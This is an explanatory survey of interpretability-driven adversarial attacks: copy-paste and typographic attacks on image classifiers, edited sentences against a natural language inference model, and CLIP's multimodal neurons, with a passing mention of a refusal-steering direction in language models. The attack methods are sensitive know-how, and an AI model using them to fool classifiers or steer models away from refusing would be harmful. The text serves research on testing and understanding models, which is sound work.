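# Adversarial inputs built from interpretations of features in vision and language models

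## How an interpretation of a unit becomes a test input

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes on the way. Much of that research produces short descriptions of small parts of a network, such as "this neuron responds to dogs" or "this neuron responds to four-digit years". These descriptions are easy to write but hard to check. One way to check a description is to build an input from it. If part of an image classifier responds to igloos, and its activity favours a particular wrong answer, then pasting an igloo into a photograph should produce that wrong answer. Researchers call an input deliberately altered to make a model err an *adversarial example*, or an attack, and they mostly study attacks as a problem of security or reliability. Here, attacks are used to test whether a description is correct.

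The experiment tests the description only indirectly, because a classifier can make the predicted mistake for unrelated reasons or resist the attack even when the description is accurate.

### Units, features and directions

A *unit* is one neuron or channel in a network. Its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input, which anyone with access to the network can record. An *interpretation* describes in human-readable terms what makes the activation large, and may also describe how the activation affects the network's output.

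A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur in an image or the past tense in a sentence. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define, but leaned towards calling a feature any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Counting every function of the input seemed too broad to them, and counting only properties that people understand would exclude structure that nobody has understood yet.

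Units in real networks often don't correspond neatly to features. A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas (2020) inspected 128 units of an image classifier by hand in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* and judged 31% of them polysemantic. According to Elhage and colleagues, units that respond to only one feature seem rare in large language models.

A common explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units. It can do this by representing each feature as a direction across many units instead of giving each feature its own unit. A direction is a list of numbers, one per unit. To get a feature's strength on an input, we multiply each number by its unit's activation and add the results. When there are more directions than units, some directions must overlap, so when one feature is active, others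 also appear weakly active. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units to give every feature its own.

If features do lie along directions, somebody has to find the directions. A widely used tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Let $h$ be the list of $d$ activations at one place in the model. The encoder computes

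$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b_{\text{in}}),$$

where $z$ has one entry per SAE feature, usually several times $d$ entries in all, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that leaves most of them at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

$$\hat{h} = D z \approx h.$$

Each column of $D$ is the vector of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of that feature in the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts both parts to make $\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$ small on average over many inputs. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the size of the entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Researchers usually fix the columns of $D$ at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match, without making $z$ any sparser.

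The penalty also lowers a feature's activation even when the feature is plainly present. Two later designs make $z$ sparse in other ways. JumpReLU SAEs keep an entry of $z$ only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and Top-k SAEs keep the $k$ largest entries and zero the rest.

An SAE feature may not be a model's only representation of a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers can find a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, in other layers. An attack that targets one such direction could fail for that reason alone.

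Neurons and directions can be tested in much the same way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats both as functions that assign a single number to every input, and an explanation as a human-readable approximation of such a function.

### How CLIP chooses a class

CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with captions, is a frequent target of these attacks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes two encoders, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers (embeddings) of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions, raises the similarity between the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs, and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs.

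The resulting model has no built-in list of classes. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each candidate class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) puts this compactly. If $g(x)$ is the image embedding and the columns of a matrix $W$ are the caption embeddings, the class scores are

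$$f(x) = g(x)^{\top} W,$$

and the highest score wins. The best CLIP model in the original paper reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples.

So the captions serve the same function as the learned weights in an ordinary classifier, and one can check which caption any number in the image embedding favours. CLIP divides each image embedding by its length before comparing it with the captions, but this rescales all class scores by the same factor, so the same class still scores highest.

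### Noise and visible features

Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes too small to see. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ of the pixels that changes the model's answer while its size, by some norm, stays under a small limit. These attacks work very well but are nearly useless as explanations. The perturbation looks to a person like random or faintly textured noise, and nobody can tell from it which property of the image the classifier mistook for which class. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is hard to learn much about the network from such an attack beyond the fact that it exists.

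A *feature-level attack* makes a visible change to the input. Casper and colleagues require that a person can describe the change and that it works across many images, so that the description holds beyond a single case. In a *copy-paste attack*, the simplest kind, the attacker inserts a natural image or a word into another input. The *source class* is the class of the unaltered input, and the *target class* is the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to predict.

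Unlike an invisible change, a visible change to an image may alter the right answer. If a large enough dog is pasted into a picture of a sofa, for example, "dog" is no longer a mistake. Casper and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful when the model's answer differs from the one a human would give for the altered image.

### From activation to prediction

If a stimulus activates a unit, and the unit's weight favours the target class over the source class, then adding the stimulus to an input should move the prediction towards the target. Mu and Andreas built their attacks this way, using units in the last hidden layer, where a single weight connects each unit to each class. One of those units contributed to the class "clean room" and also detected igloos. The example below is based on this unit, but its numbers are invented.

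A classifier gives each class a score, the *logit*, before it converts the scores into probabilities. In the last layer the logit of a class is a constant plus the sum of all activations, each multiplied by its weight for that class. What decides between two classes is the margin between their logits, and when the input changes, the margin moves by

$$\Delta m = \sum_i \,(w_{\text{target},i} - w_{\text{source},i})\,\Delta a_i,$$

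where $\Delta a_i$ is the change in the activation of unit $i$. The bracket is that unit's relative weight towards the target.

Suppose a model shown a photograph of a corridor scores "corridor" 1.5 logits above "clean room". A unit that supposedly detects igloos has an activation of 0.2, and its weight towards "clean room" relative to "corridor" is 0.8. Pasting an igloo into the photograph raises the activation to 3.0. This shifts the margin towards "clean room" by (3.0 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 2.24 logits, so "clean room" now leads by 0.74 and the prediction flips. Any activation above 2.075 would have flipped it.

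That calculation leaves out every other unit. An igloo also hides part of the floor and adds white surfaces and a curved outline, and the units that respond to these changes have their own weights. If together they move the margin by −1.0, the total shift is 1.24, "corridor" keeps a lead of 0.26, and the attack fails even though the unit detects igloos as described. If instead the description is false and the unit stays at 0.2 when the igloo appears, but the other units happen to move the margin by +2.0, the prediction flips, with a new lead of 0.5 logits.

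| Case | Unit's activation | Shift from the unit | Shift from other units | Lead of "clean room" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor without igloo | 0.2 | – | – | −1.50 | corridor |
| Description right, attack works | 3.0 | +2.24 | 0 | +0.74 | clean room |
| Description right, attack fails | 3.0 | +2.24 | −1.00 | −0.26 | corridor |
| Description wrong, attack works | 0.2 | 0 | +2.00 | +0.50 | clean room |

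Someone who looks only at predictions would misjudge the interpretation in both of the last two rows. Recording the unit's activation before and after changing the input distinguishes the two cases and takes almost no extra work.

Units deeper inside the network affect the output through later nonlinear layers, so their effect cannot be calculated from a single weight. The experimenter has to change a unit's activation and observe what happens to the output.

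### Four claims that an attack might support

Adding an igloo to an image of a corridor can make a model classify it as a clean room. Concluding from this that the interpretation of the unit was right involves four claims: the stimulus activates the unit, the unit pushes the output towards the target, this attack works through this unit, and the description covers everything the unit responds to. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, and each has its own test.

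Whether the stimulus activates the unit can be measured, and published descriptions often fail this test. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of units to a text-to-image generator and recorded how the units responded to the pictures. For the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, descriptions from six earlier methods activated their units between 45% and 58% of the time. Descriptions from their own method did so about 86% of the time, but some of that gap is expected because the method uses this same check to discard descriptions that fail.

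Building inputs from the description also catches errors that ordinary scoring misses. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "years 2000 and 2001". A common scoring method compares predicted with actual activations on ten texts, five that activate the neuron most and five drawn at random. The random five will almost never include "2001", so the explanation can get a perfect score. A test set written from the explanation has "2001" in half of its sentences, and the neuron's failure to activate on them reveals the error.

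A unit's effect on the output is separate from what activates it, and an attack needs the two to differ. A unit that responded only to clean rooms and favoured only "clean room" would offer nothing to exploit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) scores each description on both. The input score measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than neutral texts do. The output score measures whether the description fits what the model writes when the feature is clamped to a high value. Huang and colleagues found that the two can diverge widely. They selected neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL by the explanations that GPT-4 had written for them, then swapped in those neurons' activations from other inputs to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly. On most tasks the selected neurons had no more effect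 than randomly chosen ones, while neurons selected because their activations tracked the concept had far more.

A unit may detect igloos and favour "clean room" yet contribute little to a particular successful attack. The claim that the attack works through the unit is a claim about *mediation*, a term from causal statistics. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their running example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" or "she", and the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" is about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is about 13.1. To find a neuron's share in this change, they ran the model twice more. For the *indirect effect*, they kept "nurse" and set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". For the *direct effect*, they changed "nurse" to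 "man" and held the neuron at the value it takes with "nurse".

The same two runs work for the igloo. Setting the unit to 3.0 on the plain corridor photograph changes the margin by 2.24, which is the effect of the unit alone. Pasting in the igloo while holding the unit at 0.2 shows the effect of everything else. The two effects add up exactly to the total in the last layer, but they don't have to in earlier layers. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they roughly did for gender bias in GPT-2.

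Logits are a better measure of such results than flipped predictions. Suppose the unit contributes +2.24 and the other units +2.0. Holding the unit at 0.2 then leaves "clean room" half a logit ahead, so the prediction does not change back. An experimenter who counted only predictions would conclude that the unit was irrelevant, although it supplied more than half of the shift.

An attack gives the least support to the claim about coverage. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that activates on pets. The description "dog" is too narrow, but any test made only of dog pictures will pass because every dog activates the unit. "Animal" is too broad, even though every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. Only a measure that counts both kinds of error identifies "pet" as the best description. A copy-paste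 attack is like the test with dog pictures. It uses an example that fits the description, so it cannot reveal what else activates the unit.

A description can miss many of the inputs that activate a unit. Huang and colleagues studied 300 neurons from among those with the best-scoring GPT-4 explanations. They found that 64% of the inputs that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and that only half of the inputs that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. Mu and Andreas warn against taking their explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, or the absence of an explanation as proof that it does not.

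*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores descriptions on four measures that address many of the same questions. *Clarity* is whether texts written from the description activate the feature. *Responsiveness* is whether natural texts that express the concept activate the feature more than other texts do. *Purity* is whether only the concept activates it strongly. *Faithfulness* is whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. A description can score well on one measure and badly on another. None of them tests mediation, which is a property of a particular attack and not of a feature in general.

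### Descriptions and vectors

An attacker can use an interpretation in two ways, which test different things. One is to act on the description alone. If it mentions igloos, for example, the attacker pastes a picture of an igloo into the input image. If the description is wrong, the igloo will not change the unit's activation, and a recording of the activation will show this.

The other way is to ignore the words and use the unit or the feature's vector as the target of an optimisation. The attacker starts from some image, computes how each pixel would have to change for the activation to rise, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. Ji and colleagues list this technique, *activation maximisation*, among the older ways of visualising neurons. It is a form of *feature synthesis*, which means optimising a new input, or part of one, to produce a chosen activation or output. The search doesn't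 use the feature's label, so it would return the same image whether the feature was labelled "igloo", labelled "bicycle" or not labelled at all. If the image fools the model, that may well be evidence that the feature affects the output, but it isn't evidence that the label is right.

Whether an attack uses a feature's description or its vector also matters when the attack fails. Puri and colleagues examined a feature that represents the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its automatic description was just "belt". Texts written from that description do not activate the feature well. An attack based on the description would probably fail because of the wording, while an optimiser using the vector might still work well.

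Giving a language model a description of a feature can make the test inputs it writes less effective. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests SAE features by showing a language model texts that activate a feature, asking for similar ones, and counting how many of the new texts also activate it. Some features that look easy to interpret score low. In preliminary trials, adding an automatically generated description to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

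Some studies combine the two approaches. Casper and colleagues first optimise a patch that fools the classifier. They then decide what the patch resembles and paste a natural picture of that thing into a new image. Because the description comes from looking at the patch, only the pasted picture tests it.

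## Images and sentences altered by hand from neuron explanations

The most direct way to turn an interpretation into an attack is to read it and edit an input by hand. Three groups did this between 2019 and 2022, one using synthesised pictures of what a network detects, one using logical formulas and one using short English phrases.

### Objects pasted in after reading an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They ran a million training images through it and recorded a whole layer's activations at one random position in each image. An algorithm placed similar sets of activations near each other on a flat map. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations within each cell, and synthesised a small picture that would produce roughly that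 average. The resulting atlas is a grid of icons, with regions for fur, lettering, fruit and so on. Each icon represents a combination of units rather than a single unit.

Each icon also has an estimated effect on every class. If $h$ is the list of activations at one position, the estimate for class $c$ is

$$h \cdot \nabla_h \,\text{logit}_c,$$

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which it raises the logit. Outside the last layer before the logits, this is only an approximation.

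Carter and colleagues looked for attacks by taking two similar classes and sorting the icons by how much more strongly they supported one than the other. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one icon on the scuba side looked round, shiny and metallic, and also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They suspected that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Pasting something that resembled the icon into a photograph of a snorkeller moved the prediction towards "scuba diver".

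In the better-known example, one of the icons favouring "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the stitching on a baseball. In a blog post about the work, Carter (2019) described this as a possible shortcut, in which the model conflates red stitching with a shark's open mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top prediction to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball", which is arguably no longer a mistake, so the attack works only within a range of sizes.

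A third attempt, adding noodles to a frying pan to get "wok", lowered the original class's score less. The noodle icons were closer to the middle of the comparison, where the estimated difference between the two classes is small. This is some evidence that the estimates reflect real effects, but it comes from one weak case that the researchers explained after seeing the result.

They then tested the attacks on more images. For each pair of classes, they pasted ten patches, including the one already shown, into 1,000 training images of the source class. The prediction flipped to the target class in about two out of five images. When they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image, it flipped in about half. They also compared each attack with a patch of random noise, to check whether the pasted object worked only by covering up evidence for the original class.

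The noise patch is a useful control for the effect of covering part of the image, but it doesn't show whether the atlas helped anyone choose the object. Testing that would require a comparison with photographs of other objects, picked without looking at the atlas. Carter and colleagues also acknowledge that many icons had little or no effect, that they found no usable patch for some pairs of classes, and that they tested only one model. Patches optimised directly to fool a classifier work far more reliably, but the researchers were interested in their own attacks because people had put them together from an understanding of the model.

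### Formulas for where a unit is active

Readers must decide for themselves what an atlas icon depicts. Mu and Andreas wanted explanations in words, each with a score. They explained each of the 512 units in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 classifier trained to recognise types of places. To do this, they used a separate set of images in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, where each of 1,105 concepts appears, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

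A convolutional unit has an activation at each position on a coarse grid over the image. Mu and Andreas enlarged this grid to the size of the image and kept only the positions where the activation was in the unit's top 0.5% across the whole collection. The result is a mask, $M_n$, that marks where unit $n$ is strongly active. A concept has a mask too, marking the pixels that people labelled with it. The score of an explanation $L$ is the *intersection over union* (IoU) of the two masks, summed over all images:

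$$\text{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{|M_n \cap L|}{|M_n \cup L|}.$$

It is 1 if the masks coincide and 0 if they never overlap.

An earlier method, NetDissect, gave each unit the single concept with the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas extended this to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one unit. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used *beam search*. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one concept in every allowed way, scores the results, keeps the ten best, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length.

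Longer formulas fit better. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. NetDissect labeled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for the same unit has an IoU of 0.17, and it includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general.

Of the 128 units that Mu and Andreas inspected by hand, they judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. These fell into three groups:

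- For 50 units, the concepts in the formula were related in meaning, such as kinds of tower.
- For 28, the concepts looked alike but were otherwise unrelated. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" appears to describe a detector of vertical rails, for which the image collection has no label.
- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept by excluding something, as in water that isn't blue.

These figures, and the 31% of units judged polysemantic, concern only the strongest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, split each unit's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each. They inspected 128 units in the same way and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its formulas were related across all five ranges. The share rose to about 85%, though they caution that such judgements are subjective.

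### How well the formulas fit

An IoU of 0.099 is low. If the unit's mask and the formula's mask are the same size, only 18% of each lies inside the other. La Rosa and colleagues found that three-concept formulas covered, on average, 15% of the area where the unit was strongly active, and that the unit was strongly active in 18% of the area the formula covered.

The search procedure is not the main reason. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length and form. Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. But where the two methods disagreed in ResNet-18, the better formulas raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

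The fixed size of the unit's mask accounts for some of the gap. If a concept such as "sky" covered 5% of all pixels, a unit whose mask covers 0.5% could not score above 0.1 for it, even if every strong activation fell on sky. The list of concepts also contributes, because a detector of vertical rails can only get a rough description if nobody has labelled rails.

A higher IoU doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. In La Rosa and colleagues' experiment, the weakest range of activations had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, against 0.09 for the strongest range. The formulas for the weakest range were mostly unions of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the method produced the same kind of formula for untrained networks. The researchers also point out that IoU can rise just because the formula is longer.

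Formulas with such low IoU scores can still produce working attacks, partly because the attacker needs only one concept in the formula whose image activates the unit. IoU measures how well the entire formula matches the unit's activity, pixel by pixel, across the whole collection. A unit could respond to every igloo and still have a low IoU because it also responds to many things the formula omits.

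Two formulas with the same score can also suggest different attacks. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which beam search produced, and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which their own algorithm found. Both have the same IoU because no image in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room. A reader of the first formula might expect a dining room to stop the unit from responding to a ball pit, but the data contain no evidence for that.

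### Choosing what to paste

To choose their attacks, Mu and Andreas listed the units with the largest weights towards a given class and read each unit's three-concept formula. Most of the formulas made sense. For example, units for water, foliage and rivers supported "swimming hole". They looked for a formula containing a concept that seemed unrelated to the class, then crudely edited a photograph to add or remove that concept.

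The corridor with the igloo came from such a search. Pasting a cradle into a street made the model predict "fire escape", and pasting laundry machines into a forest path made it predict "viaduct". The cradle attack makes sense if the unit detects vertical rails, but then "cradle" is not quite the right description, and a picture of a railing should work as well. The attack's success does not show whether the unit detects cradles or vertical rails.

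The attack on "swimming hole" instead aimed to lower the activation of a unit that supports the class. The unit detects water that isn't blue, so making the water blue should lower its activation. The prediction changed to "grotto". The formula gives a reason to expect "swimming hole" to lose support, but not to expect "grotto" in particular to win.

A conference reviewer asked whether the results in Mu and Andreas depended on the size and position of the pasted image. An appendix to the paper varies both for three of the attacks. When the pasted image was too small, the model still predicted the original class. At larger sizes, the igloo worked quite reliably and the cradle less so. The laundry machines sometimes produced the similar class "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct".

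The effect of size is expected because a ResNet averages each unit's activations over all positions in the image before applying the class weights, so an object that activates the unit over a larger area shifts the logits further. The effect is only weak support for any particular interpretation, since a larger object also covers more of the original scene and affects more of the other units.

### What transfer between networks implies

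Mu and Andreas also tested the altered images on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on the same dataset of places. Making the water blue caused many of the networks to predict "grotto", but the igloo attack did not work across networks. They concluded that the water attack probably exploits a bias in the training data and that the igloo attack exploits an artefact of one model.

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) reproduced the ImageNet attacks of this kind with an automated search. They similarly distinguish failures that come from the dataset from those that come from a particular model's representations.

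Security researchers usually consider an attack stronger if it transfers to other networks, but transfer is ambiguous evidence about a unit. The unit for non-blue water exists only in ResNet-18, so other networks that make the same mistake must do so through their own units, and ResNet-18 might have made it without this unit too. Training on photographs in which swimming holes are rarely blue may give every network a similar unit, or each network may represent the association differently, across many units. Changed predictions are compatible with either possibility.

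An attack that works on only one network fits better with an explanation based on a peculiar unit in that network, but any other peculiarity of the network could also explain it, even one unrelated to the unit. The igloo attack's failure to transfer rules out a bias shared by all four networks, but it does not test whether the unit mediates the attack's effect.

### Edited sentences

The second model in Mu and Andreas' study performs *natural language inference*. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, it predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The model learned the task from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas examined the 1,024 units of its last hidden layer, using 10,000 other pairs from SNLI.

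Here the concepts are mostly words and parts of speech, with separate concepts for the premise and the hypothesis. Four more concepts record how many words the two sentences share. An extra operator covers a word's five nearest neighbours in meaning, so a formula can refer to words like "couch" without listing them. A unit counts as active whenever its activation is above zero, which makes the IoU scores hard to compare with those for images. The highest-scoring published example, at 0.586, is a unit that Mu and Andreas labelled "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis, which must be true of very many sentence pairs.

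Many of the formulas were shallow rules about single words. Mu and Andreas used four of them to edit sentence pairs:

| Unit | What the formula picks out | Edit | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "nobody" in the hypothesis | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 133 | couch-related words in the hypothesis | "near a couch" added to "5 women sit around a table" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
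| 15 | "sitting" in the hypothesis only | premise no longer mentions that a woman is reaching into a golf hole | contradiction → neutral | stays at contradiction |
| 941 | "inside" or "indoors" in the hypothesis | "station" becomes "pool" in the premise | entailment → neutral | stays at entailment |

In the first two cases, the edit adds the word that the unit supposedly detects, and the prediction moves in the direction of the unit's weights. Unit 39 has a weight of 0.047 towards contradiction and −0.117 towards entailment, so increasing its activation by 1 moves the margin between the two by 0.164 logits towards contradiction.

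The other two cases are weaker tests. The trigger word is in the hypothesis from the start, and the edit changes the premise so that the original answer is wrong. If unit 15 responds to "sitting" and favours contradiction, the model should keep answering "contradiction", and it does. But a model that made little use of the premise for any other reason would also keep answering "contradiction".

Unit 15 could well have a large effect. Its activation is about 28 or higher in the two example pairs printed for it. Its weight towards contradiction exceeds its weight towards neutral by 0.145, so an activation of 28 adds about 4 logits to contradiction's margin over neutral. But the golf sentences are a different pair, and Mu and Andreas report the model's predictions for the edited sentences but not the unit's activation on them.

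Someone could also have found the "nobody" attack by counting words in the training data, without looking inside the model. Earlier research had shown that "nobody" and "sleeping" were the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in this dataset. The attack's success therefore doesn't show that the explanation of unit 39 was needed to find it.

### Good explanations and accurate predictions

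Mu and Andreas also looked at whether the model predicts more accurately when the units that activate have better explanations. For each unit, they compared the model's accuracy on the inputs that activated it with the IoU of the unit's formula. In the image classifier, the correlation was positive (r = 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts). In the language model, it was negative and stronger (r = −0.60, with formulas of up to three).

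They attribute the difference to the available concepts. The objects and scenes labelled in the images are relevant to recognising places, so a unit that matches them well is likely to be useful. Whether one sentence follows from another, however, can hardly depend on a single word or on the number of shared words, so a unit that such a simple rule describes well has probably picked up a spurious pattern.

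A high IoU is therefore a promising sign for an attacker in the language model, where unit 39's formula scored 0.465. In the image classifier, a unit with a high score is more likely to be active when the model predicts correctly, and the interesting targets were units with an odd concept in the formula. The correlations do not show that the units cause the correct or incorrect predictions, because a unit might be active on sentence pairs that are difficult for other reasons.

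### Examples without a denominator

Carter and colleagues reported how often their patches worked, but Mu and Andreas don't give a success rate over many photographs or sentence pairs. They also don't report the number of edits they tried and abandoned, or the results of pasting in objects chosen without the formulas. Another reviewer of their paper complained that the section on attacks offered "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements", and was unsure what to make of it.

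The number of abandoned attempts matters because the attacker had many possible edits to choose from. The classifier has 365 classes, each with several influential units, and each unit's formula contains several concepts. If pasting a random object into a photograph had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of producing the wrong class that the attacker wanted, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A few striking successes would therefore be unsurprising even if the formulas were useless.

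The size and position tests show that the igloo attack, at least, doesn't depend on one particular placement, but they don't measure how many other objects would have changed the model's label for the same image from corridor to clean room.

Mu and Andreas warn against causal readings because their evidence is a correlation between a unit's activity and a concept that people can recognise.

### Attacks from descriptions in English

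Formulas can only use concepts that somebody has labelled in advance. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, a method that describes units in ordinary English. It takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, marks the regions responsible, and searches for the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

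where $E$ is the set of marked regions. The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions with $d$. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people would give to almost any unit, and $\lambda$, which they set to 0.2, controls how much this counts. Both probabilities come from models trained on 60,000 descriptions that people had written for about 20,000 units.

MILAN's descriptions matched human ones better than Mu and Andreas's formulas did. On a standard measure of text similarity, the descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, while the formulas scored between 0.01 and 0.03. The formulas scored low partly because they were complex and used a small vocabulary. Even so, Hernandez and colleagues call their own descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

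To find units to attack, the researchers looked for descriptions containing words with very different meanings. The description of one unit in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier mentioned both animals and vehicles, and the unit had strong weights towards "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers chose three photographs without animals or vehicles and pasted in objects of the kinds the unit detects. When they added a half-track, a military vehicle, the model classified the picture as "amphibian".

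ImageNet's full name for the class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and frogs and salamanders have their own classes. The model therefore mistook a military vehicle for another kind of vehicle, not for an animal as Hernandez and colleagues thought. This is still an error, but it gives little support to the claim that the unit mixes up unrelated concepts. Pasting in a vehicle to get an animal label is a good idea for a test, because the model can't reach that label just by recognising the vehicle. However, Hernandez and colleagues report no success rate, record of failures or comparison with other pasted objects, which are also missing for Mu and Andreas's examples. Each attack was made for a single photograph, as Casper and colleagues note.

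In another experiment in the same paper, Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. They then tested it on images with a randomly chosen, and so usually wrong, class name in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without this misleading text.

MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers ranked these 300 units by how much accuracy on ordinary validation images fell when each was removed, then removed them one after another, starting with the least important. Removing 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers ranked all units this way, regardless of description, the gain was less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped identify units that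 contributed to the errors, which the pasted half-track could not show.

The 4.9-point figure depends on using the misleading images to decide when to stop removing units. When the researchers used only the ordinary validation images for that decision, they removed 8 units and gained 3.1 points.

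## Written words that mislead CLIP

Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier to rely on written labels by printing class names on half of its training pictures. CLIP learned a similar reliance on text from images and captions on the internet, without anyone arranging it. An attacker can exploit this with only a pen and a piece of paper. This is probably the best-known attack that researchers have attributed to the behavior of individual units, which raises the question of how much the units had to do with it.

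### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

In 2005, neuroscientists described neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient sees a photograph, a drawing or the written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP that behave similarly and called them *multimodal neurons*. Unit 244 in the penultimate layer of one CLIP model responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". The unit they chose for comparison, a person detector in the older classifier InceptionV1, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

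"Text" here means letters in the picture. CLIP's other encoder, which processes captions, plays no part in these responses.

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of several sizes, but worked mainly on a mid-sized one, RN50x4. Its neurons respond to many subjects, including public figures, emotions, religions, brands and regions of the world. A neuron usually responds most to one thing and more weakly to related things. The Donald Trump neuron, for example, also responds to Mike Pence. The researchers therefore think of these neurons as representing topics rather than single objects.

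Not every concept has its own unit. In a blog post about the work, OpenAI reported that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the team never found a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information lies along a direction across many units or in some more complicated structure.

### How the units got their labels

Goh and colleagues labelled each unit by looking at images synthesised to activate it, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures. Using rendered words is unusual for a vision model, and these words suggest what to write on an object to mislead the model. The published labels are short phrases the researchers chose after looking at hundreds of stimuli.

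They also sampled 50 units from the final convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, but each of the things they responded to made sense by itself. The remaining 6% had no explanation yet. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is 64% to 88%, which accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that other people would judge the units differently.

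The team checked a few units more carefully. For the Trump unit, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them into categories by hand, without seeing the activations. Over 90% of the images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump.

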